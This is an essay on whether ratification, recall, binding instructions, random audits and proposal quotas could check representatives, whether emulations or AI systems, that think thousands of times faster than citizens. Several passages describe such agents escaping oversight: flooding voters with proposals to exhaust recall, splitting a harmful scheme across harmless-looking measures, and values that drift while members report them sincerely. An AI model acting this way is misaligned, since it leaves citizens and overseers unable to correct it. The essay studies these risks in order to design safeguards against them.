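# Ratification, recall and binding instructions as checks on representatives who think much faster than citizens

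## What accelerated representatives are and what a check on them must do

In a representative government, a small group of people makes law and policy for everyone else. Citizens cannot follow most of what the group does, so they rely on other devices to keep it answerable. Constituents may give a representative binding instructions, or remove one before the term ends (recall). A law may need citizens' approval in a popular vote before it takes effect (ratification), or it may lapse on a set date unless someone renews it (a sunset clause). Some bodies may draft and recommend laws but not enact them. All these devices developed among people who think at roughly the same speed, so that legislators and voters could do about the same amount of thinking in six months.

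An accelerated representative would break that symmetry. The term covers any person, AI system or emulation (a working copy of a human mind run on a computer) that acts for citizens and thinks many times faster than they do. The speed ratio, s, is how many hours of thought the representative has for each hour a citizen has. Calendar time is time as citizens experience it. Multiplying it by s gives subjective time, which is time as the representative experiences it.

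As an example, an assembly of 100 emulations running at s = 1,000 might draft policy for ten million ordinary citizens. The table shows how much subjective time its members would experience at that speed, at a much lower one and at a much higher one.

| Calendar time | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10 hours | 6 weeks | 114 years |
| One day | 10 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
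| A 100-day referendum window | 2.7 years | 274 years | 274,000 years |
| A four-year term | 40 years | 4,000 years | 4 million years |

At s = 10, a term of office lasts as long for the members as a full career. At s = 1,000, they live through eleven months while the citizens sleep for one night. At s = 1,000,000, they live through more time in a single calendar day than has passed since the founding of the Roman Republic.

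### Where fast representatives might come from

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) tries to work out how a society of brain emulations would live. He expects emulations to typically run at about 1,000 times human speed, with managers and rulers among the faster ones. Hardware costs would rise roughly in proportion to speed, up to at least a million times the human rate, so a faster representative would mainly be a more expensive one. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) reach a similar range by comparing computer hardware with neurons. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions.

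*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour at some chosen level of detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can write in the author's style and express the author's opinions, but will probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary leaves out. Voters who elected a person but got such a model would have a representative that agreed with them on old questions but was unreliable on new ones, which come up quickly in a fast assembly.

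Nobody has built an emulation of a human being, or of anything close. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the largest brain map so far in *A connectomics milestone*. It covers the 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, while a human brain has 86 billion. After the map's release, videos of "fly brains" playing computer games spread online, and the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring diagram records how many connections run between two neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how each cell responds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of tracing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, tracing a human brain would cost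 $8.6 trillion. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away".

Enhanced humans are less likely to think very fast. Even with the best drug or implant, a biological brain still runs on neurons, so an enhanced legislator would probably belong in the left-hand column of the table unless a computer did much of the thinking.

AI systems, by contrast, already act for people. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (Rohde, 2026) describes an anonymised case, based on research reporting from 2025, in which people chose the targets of a cyber operation and approved each escalation, while AI agents carried out large parts of the work in between and the people saw only summaries. For such a system, s can only be estimated, for example as the number of hours a person would need to do what the system does in one hour. The political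 problem therefore already exists without emulations, but they are the clearest example because an emulated legislator starts out as somebody the voters could have known.

### Faster is not the same as better

Speeding up a representative gives it more time to think but doesn't otherwise change it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience. A dull legislator running at s = 1,000 therefore stays dull, even though it experiences 4,000 years in a four-year term.

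The extra hours are still useful. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* points out that an emulation that does not age could earn a dozen doctorates. The essay also argues that people could do surprisingly little in a fictional room where a year passes for every day outside. They could not send for a missing document, and without outsiders to call an idea crazy, they would slide into groupthink and waste the year. Emulations avoid most of these problems because they can stay in touch with the world, switch to another task while they wait, or slow themselves down.

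Hanson argues for a different limit. Minds grow inflexible as they adapt to one environment, he says, and within a few subjective centuries an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones. At s = 1,000, three subjective centuries pass in 110 days. By that reckoning, an assembly would have to replace its whole membership about thirteen times in a four-year term or govern with members who had become inflexible.

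Some work does not speed up at all. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: when only part of a job gets faster, the rest sets the limit. If a share p of the job speeds up by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a new housing policy takes 100 days, with 90 for thinking and drafting and 10 for a trial in one town. At s = 1,000, the thinking and drafting take a little over two hours, but the trial still takes 10 days, so the whole job is only about ten times faster. At s = 1,000,000, the thinking and drafting take about eight seconds, and the whole job still takes about 10 days.

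Waiting for people is the same kind of bottleneck. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes a passage by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky in which the outside world appears a thousand times slower to an upload running at this speed. For such a member, a ten-minute telephone call with a constituent would feel like about a week. Members will find it far easier to talk to one another. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded person as both very powerful and disconnected from humanity. The slowness of these calls is one way members could become disconnected, even if nobody bears any ill will.

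Accelerated representatives can therefore argue, draft, bargain and do moral philosophy s times faster, but trying out a tax or asking the public what it wants takes as long as ever. Every proposal from the assembly would be based on centuries of reasoning and a few weeks of new evidence. The assembly's most surprising conclusions would probably be about ethics, where citizens have the least to test them against.

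### Should fast minds have more votes?

If a member of the assembly experiences 4,000 years under a law while a citizen experiences four, perhaps the member should have more say over it. Shulman and Bostrom treat subjective time as the right measure of how much well-being somebody gains from a longer life, and that view could easily be extended to weighting votes by speed of thought.

Copying gives a second reason. *Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked what happens to one person, one vote when a person can be copied many times. Hanson answers that one vote per emulation works badly, and that speed-weighted voting seems feasible but needs intrusive monitoring. Hardware costs suggest why one vote per emulation works badly. Hardware that runs one mind at s = 1,000 could run about 1,000 copies of it at human speed. Under one vote per mind, the copies get 1,000 votes and the fast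 original gets one, so the rule rewards people for copying themselves. Weighting votes by speed gives 1,000 votes either way. Shulman and Bostrom mention a simpler fix, in which anyone who makes copies must share a single vote with them.

The welfare argument for weighting votes by speed is open to doubt. Mogensen argues in *Welfare and felt duration* that on no known account of subjective duration does it plausibly matter in itself to how good or bad an experience is, and that some plausible accounts suggest it does not matter at all. A defender of weighted votes could reply that the case rests on how many decisions a mind must make under a law, not on how long the years feel. But speed costs money, so weighting by speed also gives extra votes to whoever can pay for hardware.

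If votes were weighted by thinking speed, the 100 members would hold 100,000 votes at s = 1,000, about 1 per cent of the total. At s = 1,000,000 they would hold 100 million and outvote the citizens ten to one in any referendum on their own conduct. Whatever fast minds are owed as residents, a vote does not check representatives who can outvote the people reviewing them. In the running example, therefore, only the ten million citizens vote on ratification and recall.

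### Delegates, trustees and hired agents

A representative can act as a delegate, who does what constituents say, or as a trustee, who uses independent judgment on their behalf. The best-known case for the trustee model is Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* of November 1774, which answered a colleague who had told the city's voters that their instructions should have coercive force. Burke had already won the seat when he gave the speech, which may have made it easier to be frank.

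Burke agreed that constituents' wishes should carry great weight and that a representative should always put their interest before his own, but he would not give up his judgment to them. He argued that lawmaking is a matter of reason, so it makes no sense to decide before the discussion, or to have "one set of men deliberate, and another decide", when those deciding may be three hundred miles from the debate. He added that Parliament is the assembly of one nation with one interest, not a congress of ambassadors from rival places.

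Acceleration strengthens the argument about deliberation. Burke objected to letting people three hundred miles from a debate dictate its result, and this looks absurd when they have missed 274 years of debate in a single referendum window. But the same speed weakens the grounds for trusting the trustee. Burke's constituents could assume that the man who came back from Westminster was much the same man they had sent, and that he would live in the same country as they did. He promised to be their faithful friend to the end of his life. At s = 1,000, a lifetime of eighty years passes for the representative in 29 days, and the time from Burke's speech to the end of 2026 would pass in 92 days.

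Citizens cannot avoid this problem simply by insisting on delegates. Rohde, whose paper also promotes its own monitoring scheme, distinguishes the authority to set a goal from the authority to decide, moment by moment, how to pursue it. If an AI system carries out a chief executive's strategy through thousands of small decisions that no one reviews, the executive keeps the title but loses much of the control. A fast delegate with a short instruction has the same latitude as that AI system, and in practice becomes a trustee for everything the instruction doesn't cover.

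Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different, as when a homeowner who cannot tell good wiring from bad hires an electrician. The usual remedies are to choose the agent carefully, watch the work and pay for results. With accelerated representatives, the gap in knowledge widens by 2.7 years of thinking every day. Careful choice also becomes much less effective, because an election selects a person as that person is on polling day, and what the representative cares about may change afterwards through insight, corruption or chance. This change is called value drift, and it is rarely a concern with an electrician because the job is so short.

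Bostrom and Shulman expect that engineering and inspecting the motives of AI systems will eventually give principals closely aligned agents. That would remove most of the problem if citizens could confirm the alignment. But they also warn that people may find it hard to verify that an AI is trustworthy even when it is, especially if it can think strategically.

### Four jobs for a check

Until citizens can verify representatives' motives, they need checks on conduct. A check can direct a representative beforehand, detect a departure from what citizens want, block a decision before it takes effect, or undo it afterwards. Binding instructions direct the representative. Ratification can block a decision, as can a rule that a body may only propose decisions. A sunset clause undoes a law by letting it lapse, while recall removes the lawmaker but leaves the law in force. Auditors, journalists and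 political opponents have traditionally detected departures, and AI proxies (software that learns one citizen's views and advises or votes for that citizen) might one day help.

Speed damages some of the four jobs more than others. By the last day of a referendum window, an instruction given on the first day is 274 years old for the members. Detection suffers because the assembly can produce more than citizens have the attention to check. Undoing suffers less than the table suggests, at least for physical things, because if citizens take a month to notice a mistake, builders have poured only a month's concrete. Payments, contracts and software are harder to undo because the members can accumulate 82 years' worth of them in the same month.

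Unlike most checks, blocking can work even when citizens have not detected a problem. If nothing passes without their approval, they can stop any measure, even one they don't understand. Sunset clauses share some of this strength, because a law expires if nobody acts. Recall does not, because citizens must first have some reason to think that a particular member has gone wrong.

### Two errors, and why they are hard to tell apart

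A check can fail by letting a betrayal through or by blocking a real moral advance. Suppose the assembly proposes to move a tenth of the pension budget into running more digital minds. There is a serious argument for this. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, scarcity gives a powerful reason to favour the digital minds. But the assembly's members are also digital minds, so the money would go to their own kind. The citizens have to decide whether the proposal is a moral advance or a betrayal.

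Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Say the assembly sends down 100 shocking proposals, 80 from insight and 20 from corrupted values. Voters who judge nine in ten correctly block 8 advances and pass 2 betrayals. Voters who cannot tell the difference and approve half of everything block 40 advances and pass 10 betrayals. Strictness alone will not help them, since each further betrayal they stop costs them four advances. If they approve a share q of all proposals, and A and B are the harms of losing an advance and passing a betrayal, their expected loss is

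80(1 − q)A + 20qB.

The expected loss is linear in q, so it is smallest at one end. Voters should approve everything if a betrayal is less than four times as bad as a lost advance, and reject everything if it is more. If they can't tell betrayals from advances, a vote is never better than the right fixed rule, so all the value of holding one comes from their ability to tell them apart.

The assembly can resubmit a good proposal next year, whereas a successful betrayal may destroy the means of correcting it, and this difference favours caution. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, above all changes that could remove the will to reverse them. But delay also harms those whom a good proposal would have helped. Shulman and Bostrom ask anyone who would privilege humans over digital minds to remember that respectable doctrines once justified the oppression of other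 human groups. A veto that protects such a doctrine prolongs the wrong for as long as the veto stands.

The two kinds of drift look much alike from outside. A corrupted assembly and an enlightened one will both have moved far from what citizens believe today, and both can supply more argument than anyone could read. Members' sincerity doesn't help to tell them apart. Bostrom and Shulman note that changed motives can be self-protecting, so a member whose values have decayed may honestly report having learned something. It is also hard to inspect how the assembly reached its views. Rohde draws on safety research to argue that complex systems mostly fail through small shifts, each defensible when it happened. Even a citizen who reads a bulletin from the assembly every morning skips 2.7 years of such shifts at a time.

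The members' values may also change in a way that fits neither error neatly. Hanson argues that new attitudes come less from moral progress than people think, and more from adapting to new circumstances. The members live in a computer, among fast colleagues, and may come to hold whatever values suit that life. Those values need not be corrupt or wise, and they could still be wrong for ten million people who live elsewhere.

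Citizens would naturally ask who gains from a proposal. That is worth asking, but the answer can mislead, because people who stand to gain from a proposal can still be right about it, as the women who campaigned for the vote were.

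## How much slow citizens can review

Someone has to read a proposal before citizens can ask who gains from it. Suppose representatives make P proposals a year, and citizens have a review capacity of R, the number they can examine well enough to judge in that time. Citizens then review a share R/P of the proposals, and the rest either wait or take effect unread, depending on the rules.

Swiss voters, a practised electorate, decide roughly ten federal questions a year, which is a realistic value for R. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns*, by Petitpas and Sciarini, puts the number of federal ballots at three to four a year. SwissCommunity's *Votes and Elections*, a bulletin for Swiss citizens abroad, reports two questions in September 2025. Its October 2025 issue lists two more for November, and its February 2026 issue lists at least four for March. The Swiss government's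 *Dates of upcoming federal popular votes and pending topics* adds two for June, which makes at least ten in ten months. Swiss voters often decide local questions on the same day, but they never vote on most federal laws, because an ordinary law goes to a vote only if enough citizens challenge it.

Suppose that the assembly of 100 emulations would make 50 serious proposals a year at human speed, and that its output rises in proportion to s.

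| Speed ratio | Proposals a year (P) | Share reviewed if R = 10 | Time to review one year's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 50 | 20% | 5 years |
| s = 10 | 500 | 2% | 50 years |
| s = 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.02% | 5,000 years |
| s = 1,000,000 | 50 million | 0.00002% | 5 million years |

These values of P are upper estimates. A proposal that needs a trial in a real town still takes about as long as before, and members might use their extra centuries of thinking time to improve a few proposals instead of writing more, though thinking faster does not by itself make them limit how many they write.

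AI companies have a similar backlog. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) uses the term "review debt" for what builds up when a laboratory trains or deploys a new system before anyone has properly assessed the last one. It cites an incident at OpenAI in which the company's own engineers, who had full access, noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. At s = 1,000, a two-month delay would give the assembly about 170 years of thinking time.

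However, ten million citizens don't all have to read the same proposals. At s = 1,000, the state could divide them into 50,000 panels of 200 and give each panel one proposal a year, which would raise R to 50,000 and match P. If each panel sat for a week, everyone would give up one week a year, which is a lot to ask but not absurd. At s = 1,000,000, matching P would require every citizen to judge five proposals a year, each working alone.

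No panel sees how its proposal fits with the others, so representatives could hide a harmful scheme by spreading it over forty proposals that each look harmless. Checking 50,000 proposals even two at a time would mean reviewing about 1.25 billion pairs.

### What voters know about the measures they decide

Even with only ten questions a year, many voters don't master each one. *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, by Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, reports an exit poll of 1,002 voters at 13 polling places in San Diego in November 2008. The poll was about Proposition 7, which would have made California's utilities get half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. The two campaigns had together spent almost $40 million. Interviewers asked what share of renewable electricity the measure required, whether it limited rises in electricity bills, and which side the energy companies were on.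 Only 2.4 per cent of voters answered all three questions correctly, although the answer to the first was on the ballot they had just marked.

People can forget a figure and still vote sensibly, so the interviewers also asked whether voters favoured more renewable energy even at higher prices. 26.4 per cent reported a vote that went against their answer. Most of these voters favoured renewable energy but voted no. Among those who favoured it, 35.7 per cent voted no, while 12.5 per cent of those who didn't favour it voted yes. Burnett and colleagues take this as a sign of a "defensive no", in which voters reject what they find complicated. They acknowledge that some supporters of renewable energy may instead have understood the measure and thought it a bad one. Voters who knew the facts did no better at matching their votes to their preferences than voters who knew none of them.

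Endorsements give voters who don't know a measure in detail a shortcut, but not always a reliable one. Arthur Lupia surveyed Los Angeles voters about five car-insurance initiatives in 1988, and those who knew only who had endorsed which initiative voted much like those who knew the measures in detail. Burnett and McCubbins (2013), in *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom*, tested such shortcuts on three measures in North Carolina and California. Endorsements had a significant effect in only seven of fifteen tests, though some of those effects were large. For an endorsement to persuade, they explain, voters must believe that the endorser knows the subject and shares their interests. Endorsers would therefore need time to study a fast assembly's proposals, since parties, unions and newspapers think no faster than voters unless they have machine help.

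Voters do learn during a campaign. Petitpas and Sciarini interviewed a different random group each day for the forty days before two Swiss and two Californian votes, about 4,000 interviews in total. The share of respondents who knew what their preferred party recommended rose for all four measures and reached 80 per cent for a Swiss climate law. In California, most answers about the parties' positions were still wrong on the day before the vote, after a $400 million campaign. Depending on the measure, between 38 and 60 per cent of respondents had a voting choice that matched their own opinion of the arguments. This test is strict, because it counts people with mixed opinions as inconsistent, and many of the interviews took place weeks before the vote. A member at s = 1,000 would have experienced the forty days as about 110 years.

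*Justifications and Citizen Competence in Direct Democracy* (Colombo 2016) is more encouraging. Colombo measured how well voters could justify their choices in 34 Swiss ballot decisions and concluded that most understand policy arguments. Competence was strongly linked to motivation, and less strongly than expected to ability. If that holds generally, a state could raise R somewhat, though not a thousandfold, by giving people time off and a reason to pay attention.

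### Choice fatigue

Asking citizens to decide more questions also makes them decide each one less carefully. *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Augenblick and Nicholson, 2016) studies a natural experiment in San Diego County, where neighbouring precincts vote on the same state propositions but some have more local contests, so the same proposition appears further down some ballots. Voters who had faced more decisions more often abstained or relied on shortcuts, such as keeping the status quo or choosing the first-listed candidate. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this fatigue, abstentions would have fallen by 8 per cent, and 6 per cent of the propositions would have passed instead of failing.

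Texas, however, has drawn the order of its propositions by lottery since 1986, and over the next three decades those at the top did no better than those at the bottom. This is compatible with the San Diego result, because there the whole block of propositions appeared higher or lower on the ballot, while the Texas lottery only changes the order within the block. The yes vote in Texas was lower by about 0.4 percentage points for each extra proposition on the ballot, but ballot length isn't random, and long ballots may simply contain weaker proposals.

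A longer list of candidates also seems to do harm. In a survey experiment reported in *Less is more*, Cunow, Desposato and colleagues found that people choosing among many candidates learned less about them and made more voting errors than people choosing among a few.

All these effects come from ballots much shorter than the assembly would generate. Even the 48 propositions Californians faced at once in 1914 are fewer than an assembly at s = 1,000 would produce in nine hours. If tired voters tend to say no, fatigue mostly blocks advances and lets few betrayals through. That protection disappears if proposals take effect unless citizens object, because a tired voter then leaves the assembly's measure in place.

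Fatigue also means that citizens can have too many votes. As an invented example, suppose they judge correctly with probability 0.9 − 0.01n when they face n questions a year. With ten questions they get 80 per cent right, which is three more correct decisions than they would get by tossing coins. With 20 they get 70 per cent right, and the advantage rises to four. It falls back to three with 30 questions and disappears with 40. Whenever accuracy falls with volume, there is some number of votes beyond which each further one does more harm than good.

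### What random audits can do

Citizens who can't read everything can pick proposals at random and read those closely. If a share b of proposals is bad, and reviewers recognise a bad one whenever they see it, then the chance that n checks turn up at least one is

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of proposals are bad, reviewers have an even chance of finding a bad one after 69 checks and a 95 per cent chance after about 300. If they recognise only half of the bad proposals they read, they need about 600 checks to reach 95 per cent.

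These numbers barely depend on P. Citizens can learn almost as much from 300 checks on 50 million proposals as from 300 checks on 50,000, so audits let them find out with little work whether an assembly has gone wrong in general. At ten decisions a year, the whole electorate would need 30 years to make 300 checks, which is too slow, but panels or professional auditors could make them.

Audits are much worse at catching a single disastrous proposal. If there is one among the 50,000, a random check of 300 has a 0.6 per cent chance of including it, and citizens would have to read 25,000 to have an even chance of finding it.

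The threat of an audit might still deter a member from slipping in a bad proposal. But if the chance of getting caught is 0.6 per cent, only a penalty at least 167 times as large as the gain will deter a member who simply weighs gains against losses. Losing a seat might be enough to stop petty favours, but it is hard to think of a penalty large enough to deter a member who could gain permanent control of the state.

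Auditors can improve the odds by checking expensive or irreversible proposals more often, although members could respond by splitting a large change into small ones. The draw should also take place after the texts are final, so that members don't know while drafting which proposals nobody will read.

### Quotas and other answers to a flood

Another approach is to reduce P. In September 2015 Roberto Calderoli, a senator from Italy's Northern League, used software to generate more than 80 million amendments to a constitutional reform he opposed. Reading them at one a minute, day and night, would have taken over 150 years. The president of the Senate, Pietro Grasso, ruled out tens of millions of them without examining them, and the Senate passed the reform the following month.

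Grasso could do this because it was clear, without reading them all, that the amendments were meant to obstruct. The assembly's proposals would be harder to dismiss, because rejecting 49,990 serious proposals unread would also mean rejecting any moral advances they contained.

A quota would reduce the number of proposals anyone had to read or dismiss. Suppose each member could submit at most five a year, publicly and under their own name, and had to explain each one in a video. Members would have to choose among their ideas, and the video would test whether they understood what they were proposing.

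Even with a cap on each member's proposals, the total grows with the number of members. If each of the 100 members made five proposals a year, there would be 500, fifty times as many as a Swiss-style electorate decides. If members could copy themselves, the total would have no limit. A quota must therefore cover the whole assembly and be based on R.

One drawback of such a quota is that the members would choose which ten of their 50,000 ideas the citizens see. They would have a reason to pack hundreds of measures into each of the ten, so the quota would also need limits on length and subject.

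The video would probably work less well for emulations than for ordinary people. Explaining a proposal on camera takes a human some effort, and somebody who doesn't understand it may get stuck. A member at s = 1,000 could rehearse for six weeks in an hour of calendar time, so a smooth explanation would give citizens very little evidence of whether the proposal was sound.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would tie production to checking more directly. They ask AI laboratories to publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and to state in advance what reviewers must finish before the next major step. The assembly could similarly hold back each new batch of proposals until citizens have dealt with the last. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the gap between build time and checking time does not measure safety, since reviewers can finish on time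 without understanding what they reviewed.

### Whether citizens could understand what they read

Even under a perfect quota, citizens must still understand ten proposals. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that the minds of rulers and ruled are roughly equal. John Rawls held that those in power must justify themselves with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, so citizens must be able to follow those reasons. Philip Pettit held that people are free only if they can effectively contest what those in power do, which requires them to recognize when power is arbitrary. Joseph Raz held that an authority can earn legitimacy by serving people well, but people must be able to judge its record.

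Rost also argues that when this parity disappears, separate checks start to fail together. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, yet legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and eventually replace the governor. Explanation, questioning and dismissal work independently, so one can be weak without weakening the others. If the overseers are far less capable than the bank, all three weaken at once, because each relies on the overseers' ability to evaluate the bank's performance.

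Suppose four checks each miss a bad law half the time. If they fail independently, all four miss it one time in sixteen. If they all fail whenever citizens have misjudged the law, all four miss it half the time, and together they catch no more bad laws than one check would.

Rost has superintelligent AI in mind, so the argument may not apply to minds that are merely fast. The paper distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people lack the tools to see, from incomprehensible reasoning, which human minds could not follow even with full access. On this account, only incomprehensible reasoning makes public justification impossible in principle. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to follow, but a diligent reader can manage it because judge and reader share the same cognitive architecture. An emulation at s = 1,000 shares it too, so by this test a speed gap alone leaves citizens with very long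 reasoning that they could still follow in principle.

If each member wrote one page per subjective day, the assembly would write 100,000 pages every calendar day, and a citizen who read 240 pages a day would need more than a year to read one day's output. But following an argument usually takes much less time than finding it. A physics student learns in about eight years a good part of what took physicists three centuries to work out. A voter needs only the shortest adequate explanation, and faster thinking doesn't directly make that longer.

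But explanations build on one another. After enough subjective centuries, a proposal might rest on ideas that take forty years to teach, and a shared architecture would not help citizens who have to vote within months. Ethical proposals could reach that point sooner than technical ones if they depend on experiences that the members have had and cannot pass on.

The argument that these checks fail together holds even if the representatives' minds are not alien. Rost calls an asymmetry radical once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to keep the usual checks working, and an electorate that reviews 0.02 per cent of proposals fits that description. Votes on new laws, decisions about removing a member, renewals of expiring laws and audits all take time from the same citizens. If citizens can make ten good decisions a year and spend eight on new laws, they have two left for everything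 else. An assembly that wanted to escape recall could send citizens more laws to vote on instead of attacking recall openly.

The assembly's 100 members may disagree and expose one another's mistakes, which is one advantage over the single AI system in the paper. Rost accepts that several systems checking each other would change the analysis. But if member A accuses member B of corruption and B accuses A, the citizens still have to decide whom to believe.

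Citizens could instead ignore the reasoning and judge the assembly by results. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to legitimacy, but doubts that it would work if the agent can anticipate and shape the measures people judge it by. Speed adds another difficulty. Ten years of reliable pensions and falling crime would be good evidence about the members as they were when they made the early decisions. But at s = 1,000, 10,000 years have passed for the members since then, so the record is much weaker evidence about what they are like now.

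## Binding instructions

Citizens who can't judge what their representatives have become can still instruct them in advance. An imperative mandate gives the delegate model legal force by binding a representative to constituents' instructions, usually on pain of recall. Most democracies have the opposite rule, the free mandate, under which no instruction legally binds an elected representative. Voters may still make demands and vote out a representative who ignores them.

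Suppose a town sends a delegate to a council that will divide the water of a river. A small town can write the delegate's instruction in a meeting, but each representative in the 100-seat assembly has 100,000 constituents, so a party, a panel or a local council would have to draft it for them. The instruction can be narrow ("accept no less than a third of the water") or broad ("protect our farms"). If the other towns then offer money instead of water, which nobody at home had considered, the delegate must ask the town, refuse, or guess. Once there is a deal, the town, a court or a jury has to decide whether the delegate broke the instruction, and the usual penalty for breaking it is loss of the seat.

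A binding instruction with no penalty for breaking it is only a promise. Van Outryve (2025), in *The electoral strategy of libertarian municipalism*, followed a group in Commercy, a French town of about 5,400 people, that grew out of the Yellow Vests protests and put up 31 candidates in the 2020 local election. The candidates signed a charter promising to endorse in the town council whatever an assembly open to all residents decided. French law gave residents no way to recall a councillor who broke that promise, so the group relied on social pressure. That may be enough in a town where councillors regularly meet their neighbours. It may be weaker for a representative who thinks 1,000 times faster than citizens (s = 1,000), because monthly meetings with constituents would feel 82 years apart to that representative.

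### From Rousseau to the constitutional bans

*Who's Afraid of the Imperative Mandate?* traces binding instructions to the Middle Ages, when many towns and assemblies held their own power, and argues that such instructions are incompatible with the modern state, which centralizes power.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave binding instructions their best-known defence. In *The Social Contract* (1762) he argued that a people cannot hand over its will, so deputies are only its agents and no law is valid until the people has ratified it. His later advice for Poland was more practical. Poland was too large for all its citizens to meet, so he wanted local assemblies to write their deputies' instructions with care, change the deputies often and make each one account for his conduct when he came home.

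When Louis XVI summoned the Estates-General of 1789, local assemblies of clergy, nobles and commoners sent deputies to Versailles with lists of grievances and, in many cases, orders. The orders mattered most on the question of how the deputies would vote. If each estate voted as a block, the clergy and nobles could outvote the commoners two to one. A vote by head would give the commoners, who had about half the deputies, a good chance of winning. Many noble deputies had instructions to insist on voting by estate.

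On 17 June, six weeks after the opening, the commoners' deputies declared themselves the National Assembly. Late that month the king told the other two estates to join them, and he let deputies who felt bound by their instructions ask their electors for new ones. Some nobles took their seats but refused to vote until they had heard from home. On 8 July the Assembly followed Emmanuel Sieyès, a clergyman and the commoners' leading theorist, and treated it as already settled that no deputy's instructions could hold up its work. Sieyès defended this in September by arguing that deputies meet to hear one another, change their minds and reach a common decision, which they cannot do if they only announce what their electors have decided. Burke had told the voters of Bristol much the same fifteen years earlier. The constitution of 1791 made every deputy a representative of the whole nation and forbade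 electors to give any mandate.

Strict mandates would have preserved voting by estate, blocking what most people now regard as an advance. But the deputies themselves also voted to cancel the main legal control their electors had over them. An assembly of emulations could use Sieyès's argument in the same way, and its members would have far more deliberation to point to.

Jean-François Varlet, a young Paris radical, tried to bring back binding instructions in his *Project for a Special and Imperative Mandate* of 1792. He wanted deputies to be "mandataries" instead of representatives, meaning agents legally obliged to follow the instructions of those who sent them. The scheme depended on citizens staying mobilised between elections to supervise their deputies. The National Convention did not adopt it.

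The idea returned with the Paris Commune, which governed the city for about ten weeks in the spring of 1871. In *The Civil War in France*, Karl Marx praised it for making councillors removable at short notice, and compared voters to an employer who quickly replaces a badly chosen worker. He also described a plan for the rest of the country, still untried when the Commune fell, in which every delegate to a higher assembly would be recallable at any time and bound by formal instructions.

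The French constitution declares any imperative mandate void. Germany's Basic Law frees members of the Bundestag from orders and instructions and makes them answerable only to their conscience, and Italian members of parliament serve without a binding mandate. Vandamme's *Rethinking the Imperative Mandate* (2024) quotes the political theorist Bernard Manin, who found that no representative government established since the late eighteenth century has made voters' instructions legally binding. So nobody knows from experience how strict mandates would work in the legislature of a large modern state.

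### Denmark's negotiating mandates

The closest thing to a long-running trial is in Denmark, where parliament instructs ministers, rather than voters instructing members of parliament. Denmark joined the European Economic Community in January 1973. Olesen, the Danish parliament's representative in Brussels, recounts in *How to make parliamentary scrutiny more effective?* that a minister came home a month later with a deal on pork prices that most parties in parliament would not accept. Pork was a major export. To avoid repeating the embarrassment, parliament and the government agreed that ministers would clear important positions with parliament beforehand.

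The Danish Parliament's page *The European Affairs Committee* describes how the committee gives ministers a mandate for meetings of the EU Council, where national ministers decide on European laws. Before a meeting, the minister explains the proposal to the committee and states the position the government wants to take. The chair then counts the parliamentary seats of the parties that object, without a formal vote, and the minister has a mandate unless those parties hold a majority. Rittelmeyer (2025), in *The Danish Parliament and EU affairs*, explains that the same principle applies to Danish governments, which can hold office without majority support as long as no majority opposes them. A minister who ignored a mandate would therefore offend the majority that could bring the government down.

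Officials do much of the bargaining. They too work from a written instruction from Copenhagen, according to the Permanent Representation of Denmark's *Decision procedure in Denmark and the EU*. If a proposal changes fundamentally during the talks, the committee may require the government to ask for a new mandate. The agenda in the Danish parliament (Folketinget) minutes, *Referat af 39. europaudvalgsmøde* (2025), includes what looks like an example, a "new" mandate for the defence minister on faster permits for military projects.

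The Folketinget's *Opgørelse over tilslutning til forhandlingsoplæg i Europaudvalget i folketingsåret 2024-2025* (2025) lists 71 mandates for the 2024-2025 parliamentary year. At least one party opposed all but six of them, and the left-wing Red-Green Alliance opposed 37. The three parties then in government opposed none, and since they held about half the seats, a minister was unlikely to be refused a mandate. Mandates give parliament more power under minority governments, which Denmark usually has.

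The system has two weaknesses that would get worse if representatives thought faster. The government decides which proposals are important enough to need a mandate, and mandates tend to come too late. Olesen reports that negotiations are often nearly over by the time the committee hears of a position. In *Beretning om EU-reformgruppens anbefalinger* (2022), a committee of the Folketinget asked for mandates at least eight weeks before the Council fixes its position, or an explanation when this isn't done. The committee has 29 members, but Olesen says that in practice one person from each party handles everything.

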